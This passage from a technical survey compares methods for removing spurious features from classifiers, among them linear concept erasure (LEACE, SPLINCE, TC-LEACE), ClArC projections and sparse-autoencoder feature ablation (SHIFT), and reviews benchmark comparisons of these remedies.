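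SPLINCE doesn't improve on LEACE in the worked example. The first coordinate becomes 0.79(x₁ − 0.8x₂) after LEACE and 2.78(x₁ − 0.8x₂) after SPLINCE. SPLINCE restores the covariance with y by scaling up the remaining signal and noise together, so the sign and the accuracy stay the same.

Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that two projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions if the last layer is refitted without regularisation. This is because an invertible linear map turns one edited representation into the other, and the new weights can compensate for it. SPLINCE's predictions can therefore differ from LEACE's only when the last layer stays frozen or is refitted with a penalty on large weights.

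With such a penalty, SPLINCE did help. Holstege and colleagues removed information about gender from representations of biographies while predicting whether the person was a professor, and information about which language online comments were written in while predicting toxicity. They gradually strengthened the correlation between the removed feature and the label in the training data, and tested on data without that correlation. As the correlation grew, SPLINCE outperformed LEACE by a wider margin in both average and worst-group accuracy. They have no theory of when this should happen.

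They also tested frozen Llama language models on sentences about people in various professions. The aim was to stop the models choosing "he" or "she" by stereotype, as with "plumber", while keeping the information in words such as "waitress". They scored each profession on both kinds of gender association and measured how much a one-unit increase multiplied the odds of "he" over "she":

| Model | Stereotype: before | Stereotype: SPLINCE | Factual gender: before | Factual gender: LEACE | Factual gender: SPLINCE |
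|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

LEACE reduced the effect of stereotypes about as much as SPLINCE but lost more of the factual information. However, SPLINCE increased the factual effect in the Llama 2 models and reduced it in Llama 3, so preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve a model's behaviour.

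### Erasing within each class

A more direct reply is to change what the eraser has to remove. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, argue that the usual target is wrong whenever the label and the attribute are correlated. Consider a score whose average depends on the label but, within each class, not on the attribute. Its averages for the two attribute values still differ by

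β × (difference between the two classes' average scores),

where β is the difference in how common the first class is at the two attribute values. In the worked example β is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the classes' average values of x₁ differ by 2, and the averages for the two attribute values differ by 1.6. Erasure over the whole population forces this difference to zero. A linear score can then meet the condition only by losing the label or by varying with the attribute within a class, as x₁ − 0.8x₂ does.

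TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), a method from He and colleagues, calculates the covariance between the representation and the attribute separately in each class, then removes both resulting directions with a single LEACE-style projection. Fitting the projection requires class and attribute labels, but it can then be applied to new examples without them.

Their main test concerned privacy, but it used a familiar spurious correlation. The task was to detect collapsed lungs in 19,237 chest X-rays, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube. Tubes appeared in 39% of the images with a collapsed lung and 1% of the others. He and colleagues took representations from RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays, and trained linear classifiers on them. The AUCs were:

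| Comparison | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung against no collapsed lung, all images | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung without a tube against neither | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Collapsed lung with a tube against neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |

LEACE hurt detection most in cases with a tube, which went from the easiest to detect to the hardest. This is the same reversal as in the worked example, but on real images. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the overall drop in performance.

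TC-LEACE did not hide the tubes completely. A linear classifier given the diagnosis could still detect them in new images with an AUC of 0.624 within diagnoses, compared with 0.822 before erasure and 0.606 after LEACE. One reason is that TC-LEACE estimated a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images that showed a tube but no collapsed lung. When He and colleagues fitted and tested the erasers on the same images, the AUCs in the two diagnosis groups were 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE, and 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE.

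The advantage also depends on a strong correlation. On 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, He and colleagues measured how much each eraser reduced accuracy in ranking images that differed in the attribute to be erased. In the most strongly correlated third of the pairs, TC-LEACE lost about a third as much accuracy as LEACE. It did slightly worse than LEACE in the least correlated third, and its improvement over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

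After within-class erasure, a probe should still predict the attribute better than chance. In the worked example, x₁ alone predicts z with 88% accuracy because the label and the attribute usually agree. Reducing a probe to chance accuracy is therefore the wrong goal when the two are correlated.

TC-LEACE needs the same labels as retraining the last layer on balanced groups, and in the worked example that retraining would also give x₂ no weight. Erasure has a clearer advantage when retraining the last layer is impractical, or when other people will train their own classifiers on the representations.

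In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) instead try to separate the features before erasing any. They measure how much harder one concept is to decode after LEACE removes another, and train a transformation of the representation to reduce this interference. With the transformation, existing erasers achieved worst-group accuracy 21.9 points higher on average than without it, and left the unwanted concept about as decodable.

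### Projection and sensitivity penalties in image models

For image networks, the best-known projection methods belong to a family called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes in detail. They start by finding a concept activation vector, v, the direction in a chosen layer that represents the spurious feature. This is done by comparing the activations of images with and without the feature, such as a watermark. The images all come from a single class because, as explained above, a vector computed across classes would also contain part of the core feature.

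The original method trained a linear classifier to detect the watermark and used its weights as v. But those weights can include components that only cancel noise. Suppose one unit computes watermark plus brightness and another computes brightness alone. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1), although a watermark changes only the first unit. A newer method uses the covariance between the activations and the watermark label, which gives the correct direction, (1, 0).

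Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) inserts an extra step after the chosen layer. With v scaled to length 1, it computes

a′ = a − v · [v·(a − m)],

where a is the activation vector and m is the average activation of the images without the feature. Every image then has the same amount of the feature, namely the average amount in images that lack it. The later layers may need finetuning, but the earlier ones have to stay frozen, because further training could move the feature to a different direction.

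The projection changes the representation of every image, including images without the spurious feature, so it can damage the core feature if the two features' directions overlap. It also applies to all classes, although a feature that is spurious for one class may be legitimate evidence for another.

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations alone and finetunes the network with a penalty:

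loss = cross-entropy + λ · (v·∇s)².

Here s is a weighted combination of the class scores, and ∇s is its gradient with respect to the activations. The product v·∇s measures how much s would change if the activations moved slightly along v, so the penalty trains the network to be less sensitive to such movements. The weights in s can be chosen to turn off the correction for particular classes, which is not possible with P-ClArC.

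If only a linear layer follows, with weights u, the gradient is u and the penalty is λ(u·v)². In the worked example, a vector fitted within one class is (0, 1), so the penalty shrinks only the weight on x₂. A vector fitted to all the data would point along (0.8, 1), and a strong penalty would push the classifier towards x₁ − 0.8x₂, the same faulty solution as before. Both methods are therefore only as good as v. (A later section compares their results with those of other remedies, and the next covers finer interventions, such as switching off sparse-autoencoder features.)

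### Why non-linear classifiers can recover the attribute

Linear erasure gives the representation the same average for every value of the attribute, but the distributions around that average can still differ. In the worked example, x₁ − 0.8x₂ has an average of zero for both values of z. When z is +1, 90% of the examples cluster around 0.2 and 10% around −1.8. When z is −1, the signs are reversed. A value of −1.8 means that z is +1 with 73% probability, while a small negative value makes −1 slightly more likely. A linear score cannot represent this pattern, but a small neural network can.

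Ravfogel and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer could still recover gender from word embeddings with 85% accuracy after INLP had reduced a linear classifier to guessing. A study by He and colleagues found the same pattern in images. After LEACE, linear classifiers predicted CelebA attributes in new images with average AUCs of 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the pretrained network, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

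The remaining non-linear information matters less if only a linear last layer follows the projection, because that layer cannot use it the way a neural network could. If the projection comes earlier, as it often does in P-ClArC, later layers may be able to reconstruct the attribute. *LEACE* therefore describes concept scrubbing, which applies the eraser to each layer in turn.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear probe with a neural network. If p is the probability that the probe gives to the attribute's true value, the method uses the gradient of

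½ · (log p − log(1 − p))²

to move each representation towards the surface where p = 0.5 and the probe is undecided. It then trains a new probe and repeats. With a linear probe and a suitable step size, each move is an ordinary nullspace projection. With a non-linear probe, the direction differs from example to example, so the method can remove information that no single projection reaches. It still relies on a probe to find the attribute, and Kumar and colleagues expect any method that does so to have similar problems when the attribute and the label are correlated.

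## Can the responsible internal units be found and switched off one by one?

Concept erasure needs data in which the attribute and the label sometimes differ. If every waterbird in the training set were on water and every landbird on land, a direction that predicted the background would also predict the bird, and an eraser would delete both. One can instead find the units inside the network that drive its predictions, work out what each one responds to, and switch off those that respond to something irrelevant to the task. This method relies on a person's judgement instead of group labels, but it only works if a person can understand the units.

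### What a sparse autoencoder provides

The most obvious units are neurons, the individual coordinates of an activation vector. Many of them seem to respond to several unrelated things, possibly because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to separate the concepts. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·vᵢ + ε(x),

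where each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that direction is active for the input, b is a constant vector and ε(x) is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Researchers call the directions features, although an SAE feature is part of the network's internal code and not a property of the input, such as a background.

The dictionary has many more directions than the vector has coordinates, for instance 32,768 directions for a vector of 512 coordinates. Training requires no labels and minimises the size of ε(x) plus a penalty λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|. The penalty pushes most of the activations fᵢ(x) to zero, so each input uses only a small part of the dictionary.

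Ablating an SAE feature means replacing x with

x′ = x − fᵢ(x)·vᵢ.

Switching off an SAE feature leaves an input's representation unchanged if the feature is inactive, because fᵢ(x) is already zero. A linear projection changes almost every representation.

### How SHIFT works

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAEs to correct a classifier. Their method is called SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming, and it has four steps:

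1. Estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's loss on the training data, and keep those with the largest effects.
2. Have a person inspect each of these and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the last layer on the original training data.

Measuring the effects exactly would mean running the classifier again for every SAE feature, with that one set to zero. Marks and colleagues use gradients to estimate them instead. If L is the loss on an example, setting an activation f to zero changes the loss by roughly

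−f · ∂L/∂f.

For example, if f is 3 and the gradient is −0.2, setting f to zero would raise the loss by about 0.6, so the SAE feature is helping the classifier. A single gradient calculation gives estimates for many SAE features. Because the loss doesn't change linearly with the activation, the researchers combine gradients from ten points between zero and the actual activation.

A person judges an SAE feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and the words that become more or less likely when it is ablated. The passages come from The Pile, a large general collection of text, so this step needs no further examples from the task.

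### A test in which the correlation is perfect

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies used to predict a person's profession. They trained a classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, which they kept frozen. They had trained 19 SAEs on different parts of this model, with about 620,000 features in total. The first step of SHIFT narrowed these down to 67, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. For example, they removed a feature that responded to words such as "she" in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, but kept one that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

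The results on the balanced test set, in per cent, were:

| Method | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT, ablation only | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Ablating 55 SAE features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
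| Similarity to keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

"Agreement with gender" is how often the prediction matches the one expected from gender alone, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

Because the four groups are equal in size, the first two columns also imply that the original classifier was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, and 25% of the time on the other two groups. Ablation changed these figures to about 93% and 85%, and retraining raised them to 95% and 91%. SHIFT with retraining therefore lowers accuracy by about four points on data like the training data. The classifier trained on balanced data is slightly less accurate than the retrained one on the same two groups, so the loss probably comes from no longer using gender, not from damage to the core feature.

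Retraining helped, even though it used the same male professors and female nurses as before, because the ablation had already removed most of the gender information. The new last layer had to predict the label from what was left, which was mostly about the profession.

None of these steps used a label that separates profession from gender. Group balancing and Group DRO could not have worked on this training set, because two of the four groups are empty. Erasing gender within each profession would fail too, because gender doesn't vary within either one. SHIFT gets the missing information from the person who judges the SAE features. It also depends on the SAEs having learned separate features for gender and profession. They probably could because they were trained on The Pile, which contains plenty of text in which the two don't go together.

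The experiment favours the method in some ways. Marks and colleagues did the judging themselves and knew that gender was the spurious attribute, although the method is meant for cases where nobody knows this in advance. Gender is also unusually easy to recognise in text because it shows up in pronouns and names.

A much simpler method also did fairly well without gender labels, with a worst-group accuracy of 67.7%. It describes each biography only by how similar its representation is to those of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a linear classifier on these similarities. However, someone has to choose keywords that cover the task and don't suggest a gender.

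Using gender labels to choose the 55 SAE features gave a lower worst-group accuracy than using human judgement, but this comparison is doubtful. With four groups of equal size, the other two figures in that table row would mean that every group had an accuracy of at least 68%, which doesn't fit the reported worst-group accuracy of 62.9%.

### Turning SHIFT into a score

SHIFT takes too much human work to repeat for hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, therefore automated it and defined a score,

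S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base),

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. The score is the share of the gap between the two classifiers that ablation closes. For the original SHIFT experiment it would be

(88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

The score uses overall accuracy, which makes ablation look more effective than worst-group accuracy does. Measured by worst-group accuracy, SHIFT closed (76.0 − 24.4) / (91.9 − 24.4) = 0.76 of the gap. Ablating the 55 neurons closed 0.44 of the gap in overall accuracy but only 0.25 in worst-group accuracy.

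*SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), includes a version of the score that involves no human judgement. It trains a probe to predict the spurious attribute, then ablates the SAE features that contribute most to the probe's prediction, usually 20. Unlike SHIFT, this requires labels for the spurious attribute. The test covers four pairs of professions, where the spurious attribute is gender, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, where it is the reviewer's opinion.

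Scores on this test are much lower than 0.86. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that a widely used SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, scored an average of 0.17 with 10 features ablated and 0.35 with 500 ablated. Even 500 ablations left about two thirds of the gap.

Model size is only one reason. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the test on Pythia-70M with professors and nurses, the same model and professions as in the SHIFT experiment. Ablating 20 SAE features gave scores between 0.02 and 0.07. But they edited only one layer, whereas Marks and colleagues edited 55 SAE features spread over the whole model. They also trained their SAEs on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about two billion for the SAEs in the SHIFT experiment. If several layers carry information about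 gender, or if one layer spreads it over many SAE features, ablating 20 features in a single layer will remove little of it.

Larger dictionaries do not necessarily help. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues found that scores on Gemma-2-2B fell for most types of SAE as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. They suspect that a large dictionary splits a broad concept into many narrow ones, such as "she" in medical text and "she" in fiction, so that a fixed number of ablations covers less of the concept. However, scores still fell with dictionary size when they ablated more features. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, had the best scores and generally improved with size, but they had no such advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M.

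Changing how the SAE is trained can also help. In an SAE, one set of weights detects each feature and another writes it back into the activation vector. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) forces the two to agree by fixing their inner product at 1. This raised the score on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity tested. On Gemma-2-2B, it raised the score only for SAEs with more than about 110 features active at a time, and slightly lowered it for sparser ones.

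Small improvements of this kind are hard to interpret because the score is noisy. Chanin ran the test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. From the spread, he calculated that two single runs must differ by at least 0.03 with 10 ablations, or 0.09 with 500, for the difference to be reliable.

Chanin also found that the score can be lower for better SAEs. He trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. With 500 ablations the score fell as training went on, and with 10 it fell for two of the four. He then tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so he could check how many each SAE had found. With many ablations, better SAEs got lower scores. Karvonen and colleagues had reported in 2024 that the score rises during training, but they ablated 50 SAE features and averaged over several SAEs.

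Chanin concludes that researchers should not use the score to compare SAEs. Ablation may still work as a remedy, because the score does measure how much accuracy on balanced data improved. But if the score is unsuitable for comparing SAEs, it is hard to tell whether better SAEs would make ablation work better.

### When the autoencoder misses the feature

Ablation can remove only what the SAE represents. In Marks and colleagues' SAEs, the error ε(x) accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations. SHIFT leaves this error in place, so any gender information it contains still reaches the classifier.

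Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested how much this matters by cutting each SAE for Pythia-70M down to its first 4,096 features, an eighth of the original number. Worst-group accuracy after ablation was only 48.6%, even though they used gender labels to choose which features to ablate, and the predictions still agreed with gender 68.2% of the time. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to just 57.1% and left the agreement with gender about the same. Retraining on data with a perfect correlation is risky because the new layer can learn to use any surviving information about the spurious feature again.

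The SHIFT score would understate this failure. The reduced SAEs closed 60% of the gap in overall accuracy but only 36% of the gap in worst-group accuracy.

Muhamed and colleagues' solution is to finetune every SAE on text related to the task. They used five biographies to retrieve eight million tokens of similar text from The Pile. Finetuning on this text raised worst-group accuracy after ablation from 48.6% to 78.8% with the reduced SAEs, and retraining the last layer then raised it to 88.5%. The missing SAE features were therefore a large part of the problem, and a modest amount of unlabelled text was enough to replace them.

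With full-sized SAEs, they report 88.5% after ablation alone, compared with 76.0% without the extra training. This comparison is less reliable because the figures for the ordinary SAEs are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, who used human judgement to choose what to ablate, whereas the choices for the specialised SAEs were made with gender labels. The 88.5% is also slightly too high to fit the other results for the same classifier, which imply at most 87% for the worst of four equal groups. After retraining the last layer, the specialised SAEs reached 89.5%, only half a point better than the ordinary ones.

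Combining several SAEs is another way to capture features that a single SAE misses, because two SAEs trained on the same activations from different starting points learn partly different features. Gadgil and colleagues tried this in two ways, each with eight SAEs, and compared them with one large SAE of the same total size. On professors and nurses, the large SAE scored 0.047. Pooling eight independently trained SAEs lowered the score to 0.021, perhaps because the pool contained many near-copies of the same gender features and the 20 ablations covered only some of them. Training each SAE on the errors left by the ones before it raised the score to 0.066. This method scored highest on all four pairs of professions but still left more than 90% of the gap.

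### Mistakes in judging the units

A person using SHIFT can mistakenly keep a spurious SAE feature, which leaves the classifier partly reliant on the spurious correlation, or remove a relevant one, which hurts its performance on the task. Some features are neither clearly spurious nor clearly relevant. For instance, one that responds to "maternity ward" carries information about both nursing and gender.

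The automated version gives some idea of how often judges disagree. In their 2024 study, Karvonen and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate how closely each SAE feature was related to gender and to profession. After they adjusted the instructions, its agreement with human ratings of 60 examples was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model often missed that a feature was related to a concept, so the researchers counted even its lowest positive rating as a connection. Newer models would probably do better.

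These errors had a limited effect on the results. Scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81 across SAEs. This shows that the two versions rank SAEs similarly, but not that the filter removes the right SAE features from any particular classifier. Checking that requires balanced test data, which someone who needs SHIFT may not have.

### Switching off units in image models

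Marks and colleagues credit the idea behind SHIFT to Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, who interpreted the attention heads of CLIP, a model trained on images and text, and ablated the unwanted ones. An attention head moves information between different parts of the input. Heads are much larger than SAE features, so a single head is more likely to carry several kinds of information.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, ablated sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in CLIP. CLIP can classify an image without further training by choosing the class whose short description is most similar to it, so they had no last layer to retrain. They divided the training images by the spurious attribute, such as water or land, and ablated every SAE feature whose average activation rose by more than a threshold when the attribute was present. They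 repeated this for each of the model's 12 layers and chose the threshold on validation data.

The improvements were small. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6% in the best layer, and average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 72.0%. On CelebA, Joseph and colleagues swapped the usual roles, so the model had to identify gender and blond hair was the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. If the worst group was the 180 blond men in the test set, this gain amounts to six more correct answers. When they allowed other groups to lose up to four points on the validation data, worst-group accuracy reached 36.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA.

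The method for choosing SAE features may explain the poor result on Waterbirds. In the training set, 85% of the images with water show a waterbird, compared with 2% of those with land. An SAE feature that responds to webbed feet would therefore be more active on the water images, and the method could remove it along with the features for water. Linear erasure has the same problem when it ignores the label. Comparing water and land backgrounds separately for each kind of bird would avoid this problem.

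Joseph and colleagues got better results on a task where they could isolate the spurious feature. Writing in an image easily misleads CLIP, which may classify a picture of a dog as a tiger if it has the word "tiger" on it. The researchers added words to ordinary photographs and looked for SAE features that were more active with the words than without. The pictures were otherwise identical, so the difference could only come from the writing.

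Ablating 495 of the 49,152 SAE features in CLIP's last layer raised accuracy on three sets of photographs with misleading words from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 points. An existing defence, which trains an extra token to put before the class name, reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the same three sets, so ablation did about as well on the first two without any training of CLIP itself.

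### Are neurons good enough?

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, and the SAE misses part of what the network represents, so it would be simpler to ablate neurons directly. Marks and colleagues planned to run SHIFT on neurons as a comparison but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. One neuron, for example, activated positively on words that began with a capital letter and negatively on many other words with no obvious connection.

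Machine learning researchers also rated how interpretable different units were, from 0 to 100. Among the units that mattered most to the biography classifier, SAE features averaged 81.5 and neurons averaged 36.0. Among units chosen at random, the averages were 52.8 and 32.6. The raters came from an online group for people interested in AI safety, and many of them may have known what SAE features usually look like.

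The ratings may understate how interpretable neurons can be. Raters might have made sense of a neuron like the one above, whose positive activations did follow a pattern, if they had judged positive and negative activations separately. Marks and colleagues also counted coordinates of the residual stream as neurons. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. No nonlinear step acts on those coordinates one at a time, so there is less reason to expect each to match a concept.

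Even if people can interpret neurons, ablating them may not remove a spurious feature. Marks and colleagues used gender labels to choose 55 neurons to ablate, so nobody had to interpret them, but worst-group accuracy still reached only 41.5%. In CLIP, ablating neurons changed worst-group accuracy by at most about a point in any layer. If a neuron contributes to different concepts on different inputs, switching it off everywhere removes its contribution to all of them.

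But ablating equal numbers of features and neurons is unfair to neurons, because a network may spread one concept over many of them. In a separate test, Marks and colleagues examined how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. Fewer than 100 SAE features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating several hundred neurons might therefore remove more of the gender information than ablating 55 did, but a person would then have to judge each one.

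Some of the advantage of SAE features also comes from their number. Joseph and colleagues increased the activation of individual units in CLIP's last layer and counted how many of 5,000 concepts this could make the model favour. A quarter of the SAE features could make it favour about 550, and a quarter of the neurons about 50. But the layer has 64 times as many SAE features as neurons, and a single neuron was about as likely as a single SAE feature to steer the model's output.

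## How do the remedies compare under equal conditions, and what do they cost in accuracy?

Most of the figures so far come from papers in which researchers compared their own method with others. Steinmann and colleagues point out that these methods often come from communities with different vocabularies and assumptions, and that researchers seldom compare a method with the ones most similar to it. When they do, the results are often hard to compare across papers.

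### Why published tables mislead

Sagawa and colleagues report that plain ERM is 60.0% accurate on the worst Waterbirds group, while Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9% and Idrissi and colleagues 85.5%. All three started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, so the differences come mostly from the training settings and how the researchers chose among them. Last-layer retraining, at 92.9%, is 33, 18 or 7 points better than ERM, depending on the baseline. The CelebA baselines differ even more, at 41.1%, 46.9% and 79.7%.

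In *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the apparent benefit of last-layer retraining also depended heavily on the network's architecture and pretraining. Across the networks tested, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group ranged from 39.6% to 82.7% with ERM and from 75.5% to 90.2% with last-layer retraining.

Many papers copy their baseline results from earlier papers. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) does this wherever it can, for fairness, but its own method uses a vision transformer. Group DRO's original Waterbirds results come from a ResNet-50, so a comparison with those results would mix the effect of the method with the effect of the network.

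### A comparison with eight minority examples

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender applied five remedies to the same trained networks. They wanted conditions like those in medicine, where data are scarce and the correlation is also present in the validation set. They used five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature |
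|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | size of the follicle |

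The first four datasets come in two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the label in 98% of the images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, it matches in 98% of one class and half of the other. In both versions, each minority group has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles is a natural dataset of 1,507 images with a weaker correlation, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

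The remedies were last-layer retraining (DFR), Group DRO, the projection method P-ClArC, the sensitivity penalty RR-ClArC, and counterfactual distillation, which adds altered images that a teacher has judged. The first four received true group labels. Each cell below gives the average-group accuracy, which is the plain mean of the four group accuracies, followed by the worst-group accuracy, in per cent:

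| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
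| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
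| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

Counterfactual distillation has the highest average-group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. Its lead is smaller for worst-group accuracy, where it ranks first on four datasets and RR-ClArC ranks first on three. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it leaves average-group accuracy unchanged and lowers worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender could not determine why, because it takes a pathologist to judge whether an altered tissue image is realistic.

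### Why the ranking may not carry over

The study's design put the two best-known methods, including DFR, at a disadvantage. DFR works best on examples that are new to the network, but Delzer and Bender gave it none, because holding some back would have left every method with less data. On most datasets DFR had only 32 images, eight per group, and the network already classified nearly all of them correctly, so the loss was close to zero and retraining hardly changed the weights. DFR came second on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly.

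Counterfactual distillation reached 94.5% on symmetric Squares, compared with 52.1% for DFR, although both methods updated only the last layer in this study. The representation must therefore have contained the core feature, and DFR did worse because it lacked suitable data. Delzer and Bender also suggest that changing only the last layer may not be enough when the features are as simple as brightness, but these results count against that explanation.

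Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage. Researchers normally use it to train a network from the start, but here it was used to correct an already trained one, whose loss was often tiny. It still more than doubled the mean worst-group accuracy.

Distillation, however, had an advantage because its teacher was again a network trained on balanced data, so it could pass on information from minority images that the other methods never received. Bender also helped devise the distillation method, and both researchers have published on it, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

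The figures are also noisy. When a minority group has only two validation images, getting one more of them right raises the average-group accuracy by 12.5 points. This noise affects methods with many settings most, because trying more combinations makes it more likely that one gets both images right by luck. On Follicles, for example, the P-ClArC model that scored best in validation reached 76.6% on the test set, while a different way of estimating the feature's direction would have given 81.1%.

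Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with group labels from SpRAy, the heatmap-clustering method, and the results give a rough idea of the noise. On Squares, these labels were wrong for fewer than ten of the 1,000 images, so the results should hardly have changed. Yet RR-ClArC rose from 79.6% to 86.8% on the symmetric version, and P-ClArC fell from 85.2% to 76.2% on the asymmetric one. A gap of several points between two methods on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

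SpRAy works poorly on complex features, and Delzer and Bender could use its labels on only five of the nine datasets. In symmetric CelebA Smiling, 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one minority group belonged there, and RR-ClArC's average-group accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. On Follicles, it fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's accuracy. Distillation avoids this problem because it needs no group labels.

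The remedies also differ in computing time. DFR converged within a few epochs and P-ClArC usually took a minute or two, whereas Group DRO needed hundreds of epochs, and sometimes over a thousand. Distillation took the most computing time because it required training an image generator and producing four altered versions of every training and validation image.

### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

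Yang and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, though it doesn't include distillation or the ClArC methods. They trained over 10,000 networks to test 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each method on each dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and reran the best combination with three random seeds.

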